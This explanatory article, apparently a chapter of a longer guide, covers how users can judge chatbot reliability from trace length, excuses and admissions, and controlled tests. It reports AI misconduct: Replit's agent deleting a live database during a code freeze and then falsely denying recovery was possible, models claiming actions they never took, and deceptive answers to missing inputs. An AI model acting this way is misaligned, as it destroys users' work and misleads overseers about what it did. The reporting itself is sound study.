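The meaning of a long trace also depends on the model that produced it. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models attempt each of 150 MATH-500 problems three times. They then divided each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups by length.

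| Model | Correct, shortest tenth | Correct, best tenth | Correct, longest tenth | Likelihood ratio of the longest tenth for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 44.4% | 4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 24.4% | 7.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100% | 84.4% | 0.8 |

The last column follows from the published percentages. Here the likelihood ratio compares wrong answers with right ones, instead of missing abilities with present ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 91 answers wrong and 359 right. The longest tenth held 25 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones:

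likelihood ratio = (25 ÷ 91) ÷ (20 ÷ 359) ≈ 4.9

An unusually long trace was substantial evidence of an error for DeepSeek-R1 and for the smaller model trained to imitate it. It was weak evidence of an error for QwQ and slight evidence against one for Qwen3. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% in the second-shortest tenth of traces to 69% in the second-longest, then rose to 84% in the longest, though Zhai and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. Each tenth contains only 45 traces, so a ten-point difference between two tenths could easily be due to chance.

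Some of the errors in the longest traces may have occurred because the model reached a length limit before it could give an answer. Zhai and colleagues say they limited traces to 8,192 tokens, but they also report an average of 8,898 words for the longest tenth of Qwen3's traces, so it is unclear how strictly the limit applied.

A trace can also be long because the model keeps writing after it has done the necessary work. Zhai and colleagues cut correct traces off after each step and forced the model to answer at once. If k is the first step after which it gave the correct answer, and N is the total number of steps, the redundant share is:

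redundancy = 1 − k ÷ N

In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps but could give the correct answer after the first, so 98.8% of the steps were redundant. In another, it needed all 45 steps. Average redundancy in correct traces was 61% to 93%, depending on the model and the problem set. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, had to answer from the shortened traces, average redundancy was 31% to 60%. Much of the length therefore did not reflect how much work the problem required.

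Zhai and colleagues attribute the excess to training that rewards a correct final answer but does not penalize length. In their mathematical model, each further attempt can only raise the chance of success, so there is never a reason to stop. Real models don't quite fit this assumption, because they sometimes reach a correct answer and then abandon it.

Other studies also found that wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four sets of questions. But the lengths overlapped too much for length alone to show whether a particular answer was right.

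Longer traces went with slightly better results on a task that required models to find causes and effects in real texts. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.50 in the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with its longest. F1 combines the share of correct links that a model finds with the share of its proposed links that are correct. The correlation between length and score was statistically significant for only two models, and below 0.2 for both. A model may need more text to find many causal links than to find one number, so a short trace could mean that the model missed some links.

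### Changes of strategy and expressions of doubt

When a product shows the trace, a user can also see what it contains. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones. These are raw counts, and a longer trace has more room for any phrase, so they are weaker evidence of a struggling model than they seem. An appendix links the same figures to the single word "alternatively" in traces from Nvidia's Nemotron models.

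To separate content from length, Lee and colleagues sorted 960 traces from a small Nemotron model into five groups by length and compared wrong and correct traces within each group. Changes of strategy were rare, at fewer than 0.08 per 100 words. Repeated calculation of the same numbers was a better sign of an error. In the group with the shortest traces, it occurred 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 in correct ones. The difference persisted in every group except the longest.

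On the whole, a large number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" in a reasoning trace mainly shows that the trace is long. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of such words had an AUROC of 0.807. After a statistical adjustment for length, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues likewise found about 0.5 expressions of doubt per 100 words in both wrong and correct traces. But in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), doubt was more frequent in wrong traces than in correct ones of the same length on a set of abstract puzzles, while a second set of tasks showed no clear difference.

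A model whose long trace ends in failure may still have been able to solve the problem. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the small Nemotron model worked out the correct answer, 279, but kept checking it until it ran out of tokens and never gave a final answer. This failure is more accurately described as not stopping in time, though someone who saw only that the answer was missing might conclude that the problem was too hard for the model.

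### Other reasons for a long reply

Longer outputs are more often wrong, probably mainly because hard questions take more steps to solve and models fail at them more often. A user deciding which of twenty answers to check can still use length as a guide, since answers to hard questions deserve checking anyway. Length is less useful for judging whether the chatbot had unusual trouble with one particular question. A proof, for example, may be long because every proof of that theorem is long.

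The product's settings affect length too. A user may have chosen brief replies months ago, or the provider may have changed the system prompt to make the chatbot more talkative. Length is also hard to compare across formats. A table or code block can be longer than a paragraph without indicating any doubt, and spoken replies tend to be shorter than written ones.

Users of commercial chatbots usually see only a summary of the reasoning trace, if they see any of it, and the summary's length need not reflect the length of the original. Waiting time is a poor substitute for trace length, because a delay may come from a web search or a busy server. Most of the findings on traces come from open models whose full output researchers could read. *SELFDOUBT* reports that even with full access, trace length is an inconsistent guide across models. It proposes comparing how often expressions of doubt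 appear in a trace with how often the model checks its own work there.

### Comparing a reply with the usual length

Because normal length varies so much, a word count means little until the user compares it with the same chatbot's replies to similar questions. Lee and colleagues used a rule of this kind on traces. They compared each trace with others that the model had written for the same problem, and flagged it if its z-score was above 2:

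z = (length − average length) ÷ standard deviation

Comparing traces for the same problem removes the effect of its difficulty.

Suppose someone learning German often asks a chatbot what a word means. The last eight replies had 30, 40, 48, 50, 50, 52, 60 and 70 words. Their average is 50 and their standard deviation is 12. A new reply of 86 words has a z-score of (86 − 50) ÷ 12, or 3, which makes it unusually long by Lee and colleagues' rule.

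The user should first look for an innocent reason. If the word was "Schloss", which can mean either a castle or a lock, the chatbot needed more space to explain it. If there is no such reason, how much the length changes the probability of an error depends on the likelihood ratio, which the user doesn't know. The ratios from Zhai and colleagues' mathematics problems can give some idea of the range. If the chatbot normally gets 10% of these questions wrong, DeepSeek-R1's ratio of 4.9 would raise the probability of an error to about 35%, while Qwen3's ratio of 0.8 would lower it to about 8%.

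Even with the higher ratio, the long reply is more likely to be right than wrong, so it would be reasonable to look the word up in a dictionary but not to dismiss the answer. The comparison also requires the same model and settings throughout. If the provider released a new model between the eighth reply and the ninth, the extra 36 words may just be the new model's style.

### How long explanations affect readers

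Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people tend to trust longer explanations more. In their experiments, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 179 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

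The researchers prompted the models to write nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, depending on the model. The briefest versions, of about nine words, stated only the answer and the level of confidence. The model's answer to each question was the same in all nine versions, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate.

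Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The data were 25 times as likely if the difference between long and short explanations was real as if there was none. But the longer text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

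Participants did poorly partly because the researchers varied the stated confidence without regard to whether the answer was correct, so "I am sure" gave them no useful information. In a separate experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the default explanations did not convey.

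Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, and found that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A short "I am not sure" can therefore help a reader more than an extra paragraph, if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty.

Most participants were not experts in the subjects of the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A physicist might use the detail in a long explanation of a collision to find a faulty step, but someone who can't check the steps should not be more confident in an answer because its explanation is long.

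### Explanations after a failure

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models explained their answers, and nobody had told them that they had failed. None of the other studies described here measured the length of a chatbot's explanation of a failure either. The studies therefore provide no likelihood ratio for judging whether a long excuse indicates a missing ability.

There is no obvious reason to expect a ratio far from 1. The length of such an explanation depends heavily on how the user asks. A chatbot is likely to answer "What happened?" in a sentence and "Explain exactly why you failed" in several paragraphs. A chatbot that lacks an ability can also give a very short reply, such as the "Yup!" in the stopwatch case.

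To find out whether the length of a particular chatbot's explanations means anything, a user would have to collect explanations of failures whose causes they already know. They might ask for a summary of a file they haven't attached, which the chatbot could summarize if it had the file, and then for a task that needs a tool the product lacks. They would repeat both kinds of request many times, ask for an explanation in the same words each time, and compare the lengths. Without such a comparison, length should not change the user's estimate of the chatbot's ability. A long explanation may still be useful if it contains a claim the user can check, such as a file size limit.

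## What evasive answers, excuses and admissions show

Suppose a chatbot adds up the expenses in a spreadsheet and gets the wrong total. When the user points this out, it might apologize, blame the file or the user, or repeat that the total is correct. Each of these replies can follow several kinds of failure, so the type of reply is weak evidence of whether the chatbot can add up a spreadsheet. The details can be more useful, because some replies contain a prediction that the user can check.

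### Common replies and what they predict

| Reply | Example | What could produce it | What the user should find if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific admission | "I left out row 14." | A slip in a task it can usually do, or a task beyond its ability | The total is too low by the amount in row 14 |
| Vague apology | "You're right, I should have been more careful." | Any cause, or no mistake at all | Nothing in particular |
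| Technical excuse | "The file is too large for me." | A size limit, a missing file reader, or a task beyond its ability | A smaller file works |
| Blaming the user | "You didn't ask me to include tax." | An unclear request, or any other cause | A clearer request works |
| Insisting on success | "I checked, and the total is correct." | Any cause, or no mistake at all | A spreadsheet program gives the same total |
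| Promising to deliver later | "I'll have the corrected total in an hour." | No tool for working in the background, or a task beyond its ability | The total arrives |
| Refusal worded as inability | "I can't work with financial documents." | A provider's rule, a missing tool, or outdated training text | It fails with every financial document |

A specific admission is the easiest to check. Suppose a chatbot says it skipped row 14 when it totaled a spreadsheet. If row 14 contains $86.40 and the total is exactly $86.40 too low, the admission is very probably correct, because few other mistakes would leave the same gap. If the total is $212 too low, the admission is wrong or incomplete. Even a correct admission may not come from memory, since the chatbot can reread the spreadsheet. Skipping one row also doesn't show that the chatbot can't total a spreadsheet.

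A technical excuse gives a less precise prediction. A chatbot might blame a file's size for its mistake in adding up a thousand rows. If it also gets a ten-row file wrong, size cannot be the whole explanation. If it gets the ten-row file right, the excuse gains some support, but the chatbot may have succeeded by luck or because ten numbers are easier to add than a thousand.

A chatbot that blames the user or insists on its answer may be right, because users sometimes add up the wrong column or forget to mention tax. The user learns more by checking the total in a spreadsheet than by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

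When a chatbot promises to deliver something later, it often doesn't, because in an ordinary chat the model works only while replying to a message. Some products can run tasks in the background, but they usually show the task in a list or send a notification. If neither appears, waiting is unlikely to help.

When a chatbot says it can't do something, it may mean that it lacks the ability or that a rule forbids it. For example, a chatbot might say it can't work with financial documents but still add up a column of football scores in the same file format. That would show it can read such files, so a rule or a false denial would be the more likely explanation. The provider's published policies may show whether such a rule exists.

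### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes software from descriptions in ordinary language, made a true admission and a false denial about the same accident. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours building an app with it. He had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing, but it deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

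Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as calling this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and saying, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." It admitted running commands without permission and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of an app, would not work. SaaStr reports that it claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin then recovered the data.

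Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, so that part of the confession was true. The claim about the rollback was false, and Lemkin could have found this out from Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack pointed out, described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad explained the false claim by saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If he was right, the agent lacked information that Lemkin might have supplied by pasting the relevant part of the guide into the chat. The missing documents explain why the agent didn't know about the rollback, but not why it said that every version was gone.

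If Masad's explanation is right, an agent with access to the documents will mention the rollback when a user has lost data. Replit gave the agent that access, so users could check this. The agent's own story about panicking can't be checked the same way, because it is unclear what anyone could observe that would distinguish panic from some other reason for running the wrong command. SaaStr repeats the story as part of the cause, with "panicked" in quotation marks.

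The false denial could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. SaaStr says the denial nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. But opening the guide would have been more reliable than challenging the agent in the chat, because the agent would still have answered without the documents.

### Actions that never took place

Some false explanations contain invented events. Shortly before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and that it had lied about a unit test (a small program that checks whether a piece of code works). The cover-up was his interpretation, but a false test report is serious whatever its cause, because the user may stop looking for the bug.

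*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis on how people respond to chatbot errors, describes a milder case. A user asked ChatGPT for the page with drivers for an Acer laptop and got one wrong link after another. ChatGPT apologized and said the link may have changed "since I last checked". Erdal points out that it had not checked anything. The excuse sounds reasonable because web addresses do change, and a person who gave it would probably be telling the truth.

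In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model also claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and added details when users questioned it. OpenAI has released several newer models since then, so the finding cannot show how often today's chatbots do the same.

Training may encourage some inventions of this kind. Halstead and Westover examine deliberative alignment, a training method in which a second model scores the first model's answers without seeing its reasoning trace. If a user asks the first model to reason in a particular way, the scoring model cannot always detect whether it did. A model that falsely claims to have followed the instruction could then receive a higher score than one that admits it did not. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence of how often models learn to make such claims.

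When a chatbot has really done something, there is usually evidence of it. A web search should produce links to pages that exist, and an edited file should contain the edit. Many products also show the code that a chatbot has run, along with its output. If no such evidence is visible, the action may still have happened, because some products hide tool use. But users should not skip a check that matters just because the chatbot says "I double-checked."

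### Admissions under pressure

People who catch a chatbot in a false statement often press it to admit the mistake, but a chatbot may also admit to mistakes it never made. In the AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger opened a new chat and told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and that the company had followed its advice. ChatGPT apologized, although it had never given that advice.

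In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce text in the form of an apology because they echo what people say. They also doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologize, since apologizing means expressing remorse and taking responsibility. Either way, a chatbot's apology is poor evidence of a problem if the chatbot also apologizes when nothing has gone wrong.

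The same problem affects answers to factual questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models often changed their answer when someone challenged it, reworded the question or asked again. If a chatbot drops correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones, a changed answer is little evidence that the first one was wrong.

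An example with invented numbers shows how much an admission can be worth. A chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user replies "That's wrong" to every answer. The chatbot backs down on 18 of its 20 wrong answers and on 40 of its 80 right ones:

| | Backs down | Stands firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Answer was right | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

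Of the 58 answers it takes back, only 18 were wrong, so the admission raises the probability of an error from 20% to 31%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. When the chatbot keeps its answer, the probability falls to about 5%. At these rates, keeping an answer is stronger evidence that it was right than taking it back is that it was wrong. If a chatbot always keeps its answers, as ChatGPT's voice mode seemed to do in the stopwatch case, the fact that it kept one is no evidence that the answer was right.

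Kim and colleagues saw little benefit from follow-up questions in a small study from June 2024. Sixteen people answered factual and mathematical questions with the help of ChatGPT. They then tried each question again and sent follow-up messages. The researchers suggested wordings such as "I think you are wrong. Try again." People kept their original answer in 44 of the 47 second attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and these changes did not correspond to changes in their answers. The study was too small to measure the effect of any particular message, but it suggests that questioning a chatbot can make people surer of an answer without improving it.

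The Replit confession also came from a conversation in which the user pressured the agent. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had berated the agent and asked it to write an apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke argues that forcing a coding assistant to admit its mistakes is a bad idea. That is one commentator's opinion, but a user who wants the data back would do better to ask, for example, where the product keeps its backups.

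### Questions that suggest their own answer

Users often ask a chatbot to admit a failure and also propose a reason for it. In WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, Erdal identified 24 in which a user recognized an error and pursued it over several messages. He analyzed excerpts from six of them in detail. One of the four practices he describes is suggesting why the error happened and treating the chatbot as able to confirm the explanation. For example, users asked whether it had hallucinated (made something up) or deceived them.

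Erdal argues that the chatbot's replies mirror the way the user treats it, which he calls "performative accountability". If so, a user who treats an error as misconduct is likely to get a reply that reads like a confession. Erdal selected conversations in which users pursued an error, so they cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that a chatbot can repeat a user's theory as its own explanation.

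He considers such explanations inevitably misleading, because a model has no motives and no memory of why it produced an earlier reply. "Inevitably" may be slightly too strong, given Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", but a user in an ordinary chat cannot tell which part of an answer has a real basis.

For the spreadsheet, a leading question would be "Did you get the total wrong because the file was too large?" A chatbot can just say yes, and the user learns nothing new. A neutral version would be "What could explain the wrong total, and how could I check each explanation?" This suggests no cause and asks for predictions, so the user can discard explanations that don't fit.

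A neutral question can't give the chatbot information it lacks. If the product cut off the file after row 500 and the model received no notice of this, the model may not mention the possibility, however carefully the user asks. Asking what the last row contains might work better. If the chatbot gives the contents of row 500 and the file has 900 rows, the user has found a likely cause without relying on the chatbot's explanation.

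### What would have changed the answer

Many excuses imply that a different request would have worked. For example, "Your formatting instruction confused me" implies that the chatbot would have answered differently without that instruction. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether models can make such judgments about themselves.

In one type of task, researchers ran a prompt several times, changed it, and ran the new version several times to see whether the model's most common answer changed. In a separate request, they showed the model both versions and asked whether its answer would differ. They could then check its prediction against the earlier results.

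The leading models sometimes failed to predict their own answers in simple cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini did so in all 10. Yet both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake that resembles an ordinary excuse. It was asked how many hours a girl and her mother would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if together they placed six pieces a minute. It was also told, in the same prompt, to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Opus ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five attempts.

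Zeng and colleagues then asked Opus which of three parts of the prompt had most influenced the answer. Opus chose the instruction to give a smaller number. But removing that instruction changed none of the five answers, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five, mostly to 60, the number of minutes. Opus had picked the most conspicuous part of the prompt, and a user who believed it would have deleted an instruction that had no effect on the answers.

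Models can also misjudge their own chance of success. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers showed Opus the expected answer and asked how likely it was to give the same one. It estimated 60%, but it had given a different answer in all five attempts. The benchmark scores such estimates with the formula:

score = 1 − (estimate − actual rate)²

This estimate still scored 1 − (0.6 − 0)², or 0.64, which makes a bad prediction look fairly good. Simple rules can score even higher. If a change to the prompt affects a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of the best such rule:

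skill = model's score − score of the best simple rule

A skill of 0 means that the model's predictions are no better than the rule's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147 across nine types of task. Even a perfect model would usually score below 1, because skill counts only what the model adds to the simple rule's score. If the rule scored 0.6, the highest possible skill would be 0.4. Even so, 0.147 is too low for users to rely on a model's opinion about how they should have worded a request. The models that are strongest in general did not always have the highest skill.

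Rewording the questions did not help much. Three alternative wordings, tested on six leading models, changed the average score over five types of task by at most 0.020. This suggests that phrasing is not the main reason chatbots have difficulty predicting their own behavior. All of the wordings were neutral, so the result doesn't show what leading questions would do.

Training improved these predictions in three open models, but apparently not by giving them reliable access to their own workings. After extra training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model could, although another pair of models did have an advantage in predicting their own behavior. A user who wants ideas about why a request failed might therefore get equally good ones from a different chatbot.

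The benchmark used short texts, without files, tools, memory or long conversations, and covered only some of what a chatbot might say about a failure. In preliminary tests, Zeng and colleagues found that self-reports could provide useful hypotheses, though the effects were small and varied with the setting. If a chatbot suggests that the formatting instruction caused the failure, the suggestion is worth testing by removing that instruction, and worth believing only if the request then works.

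### How explanations affect the reader

Chatbots also use explanations to defend answers, and people find such defenses persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers:

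| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

One-sided arguments led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against, shown together, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear. People who saw the full trace made just as many correct judgments as those who saw both sides. People who saw either the summary or both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

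The paper also says that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3%), followed by those who saw one-sided arguments (43.9%), traces (41.9%) and arguments for and against (40.9%).

Each group also made only about 200 judgments, so a difference of almost ten percentage points in accuracy between two groups could be due to chance, and the gap between the best and worst groups was only 6.6 points. Asking a chatbot for the case against its own answer is a reasonable habit, especially when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences, but this experiment is weak evidence that it works. One model gave the answers and a different one wrote the arguments, and a chatbot might be less critical of an answer it has just given.

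In 83% of cases, participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full traces. The model that wrote those arguments had played no part in producing the answers. People can therefore feel that they understand a chatbot's reasoning after reading an explanation that contains none of it.

Kim and colleagues tested explanations on a larger scale, together with links to sources. In their main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions after seeing a reply from an invented AI system. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in summer 2024, and half were wrong.

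Participants agreed with wrong replies 78.2% of the time when the reply contained only an answer. Adding an explanation raised this to 82.8%, while adding sources without an explanation lowered it to 68.2%. With both, agreement was 76.9%. For correct replies, explanations and sources each increased agreement. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

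Sources seem to help mainly when people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the reply was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so opening them may not account for the whole difference.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Only three questions had explanations that contradicted themselves, so something else about those questions may have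 contributed to the difference.

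## How to test for a claimed capability

Explanations can make people more confident in wrong answers, so a user needs evidence that does not depend on what the chatbot says about itself. The user can get this evidence by giving the chatbot a task with a known correct result and checking its output against that result.

User complaints are no substitute for testing a capability directly. For SlashGear's *4 Tasks ChatGPT Is Terrible At*, reviewers spent hours trying functions that users had reported problems with. ChatGPT handled several of them, including transcribing text from images and setting regular reminders, though the reviewers found real failures elsewhere.

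The procedure has seven steps. A quick check can end after the fourth, but someone who plans to rely on an ability for months should go through them all.

### Step 1: Choose a result outside the chat

A chatbot's answer to "Can you edit my calendar?" is only a claim. The user should turn it into something they can observe, such as "My calendar now has an entry called Dentist at 3 p.m. on Friday." Writing this down before the test, along with how large an error is acceptable, helps because a near miss is tempting to accept afterwards.

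This step keeps the user from mistaking a chatbot's claim of success for actual success. For example, *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests for language models, tested the small model Qwen3-4B on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, this takes at least 127 moves.

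While solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Qwen3-4B illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23, then reported at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg. Someone who read only the final line would have recorded a success. Counting the moves would have been enough to reject the claim for anyone who knew the minimum number of moves the puzzle requires.

### Step 2: Choose a task the chatbot cannot guess or recall

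A chatbot can give a correct answer without having the ability being tested. If a user photographs the first page of *Pride and Prejudice* and asks for a transcription, the model may recognize the opening words and complete the page from its training text. A printed page of the user's own notes is a better test.

A random code is better still, because the chance of guessing it is easy to work out. If each of six characters is a capital letter or a digit, there are 36⁶ possible codes, or about 2.2 billion. One correct answer practically rules out a guess, whereas a chatbot would have a 50% chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question about the same page. The code should come from dice or a password generator, because a code the chatbot made up would already be in the conversation.

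The task should also be close to what the user needs. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models’ Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested how well language models predict characteristics of individuals from tables of data. Performance varied widely, even between tasks that used the same dataset, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on a similar one. For example, a chatbot that finds a code on a page has received the page but may still summarize it badly.

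### Step 3: Start a new conversation

Running the test in a new chat, with any memory feature turned off, prevents earlier claims from influencing the result and the model from finding the answer in a previous message. If the original failure happened in a long conversation, the user can repeat the test there afterward. If the model succeeds in the new chat but fails in the old one, that suggests something in the old conversation interfered.

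The request should be neutral and say what to do if the task is impossible, for example, "What code is on page 47? If you can't find one, say so." Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends telling the model it can say "I don't know" and suggests asking for direct quotes. A user who would not normally include an instruction for impossible tasks should also test the request without it, since that is how they will use the chatbot.

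### Step 4: Run a control with the input missing

In the control, the user makes the same request but leaves out something the chatbot needs. For example, the user asks the chatbot to read a sign in a photo without attaching the photo. The chatbot should reply that there is no photo. If it confidently describes a sign, it has invented the answer, and a confident answer in the real test will not show that it saw the photo.

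OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes the same method on a larger scale. OpenAI took questions about charts from scientific papers and removed all the images. Its earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. When the models had to answer questions with a broken web browsing tool, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5.

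OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks, with disabled tools or missing content, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The improvement may therefore be smaller for kinds of missing input that the training did not cover.

The next results show how easily such an improvement can disappear. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

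| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image missing, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Image missing, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible programming task | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The missing-image figures count any attempt to answer, so they are not directly comparable with the 9% for GPT-5. The difference between the two formats is still informative, because an instruction such as "Only output an integer" leaves no room to say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction. OpenAI found deception in only 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses in a sample of real traffic, so the rates above do not apply to ordinary requests in which nothing is missing.

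Suppose someone uploads a chart, demands a single number and gets "42". If GPT-5.2 always answered when the chart had arrived, an answer would be 1 ÷ 0.888, or about 1.1, times as likely with the chart as without it. Getting a number is therefore almost no evidence that the model saw the chart. With a lenient format, this likelihood ratio would rise to about 1.9. Asking for the chart's title, which the user can check, would be far more useful.

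Anthropic has tested whether its models invent results when a tool or content is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on 500 prompts of each kind. When a prompt required a tool that the model did not have, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing a result in 26.0% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 89.5%, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. When an attachment or other content was missing, Opus 4.7 avoided invention in 91.8% of cases and Mythos Preview in 93.8%.

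Newer models are not better in every respect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some deceptive behaviors were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A user can run the control on their own product in a minute, and the result is more informative than a provider's figures for an older model.

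If the chatbot gives the correct answer in the control, the answer must have been available from another source, such as the file name, a saved memory or the training text, and the user needs a different task. If the chatbot correctly says that the input is missing, the user still needs to run the real test, because a chatbot that detects a missing photo may misread one that is there.

### Step 5: Change one condition at a time

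Suppose a chatbot gets the total on a photographed receipt wrong. The user takes a sharper photo, rewords the request and switches to another model, and the total is now right. Any of the three changes could have fixed the problem, so the user doesn't know which one to make next time.

A better approach is to change only one thing at a time. If the user types in the prices and the total is then correct, the chatbot can add them up but probably misread the photo. If the chatbot can total a photo of three items but not one of forty, the size of the task matters. The user can also turn a tool on or off, or try the same request in a typed chat instead of a voice chat.

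Rewording matters most when the original request left something out, because the chatbot may not ask for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for further context much less than GPT-5.2 did in health conversations. For the receipt, the user could state whether the total should include the tip.

A small change in wording can also change which model answers without the user noticing. When OpenAI released GPT-5, a router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, and a phrase like "think hard about this" could affect its choice. Users who can select a model by hand should do so before comparing two wordings.

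If a change seems to help, the user should undo it and check that the failure returns. Otherwise, if the chatbot succeeds half the time anyway, the user may mistake a useless change for a solution.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers disagreed about what it means when a model fails at a long task. Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models could solve small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but that their accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size.

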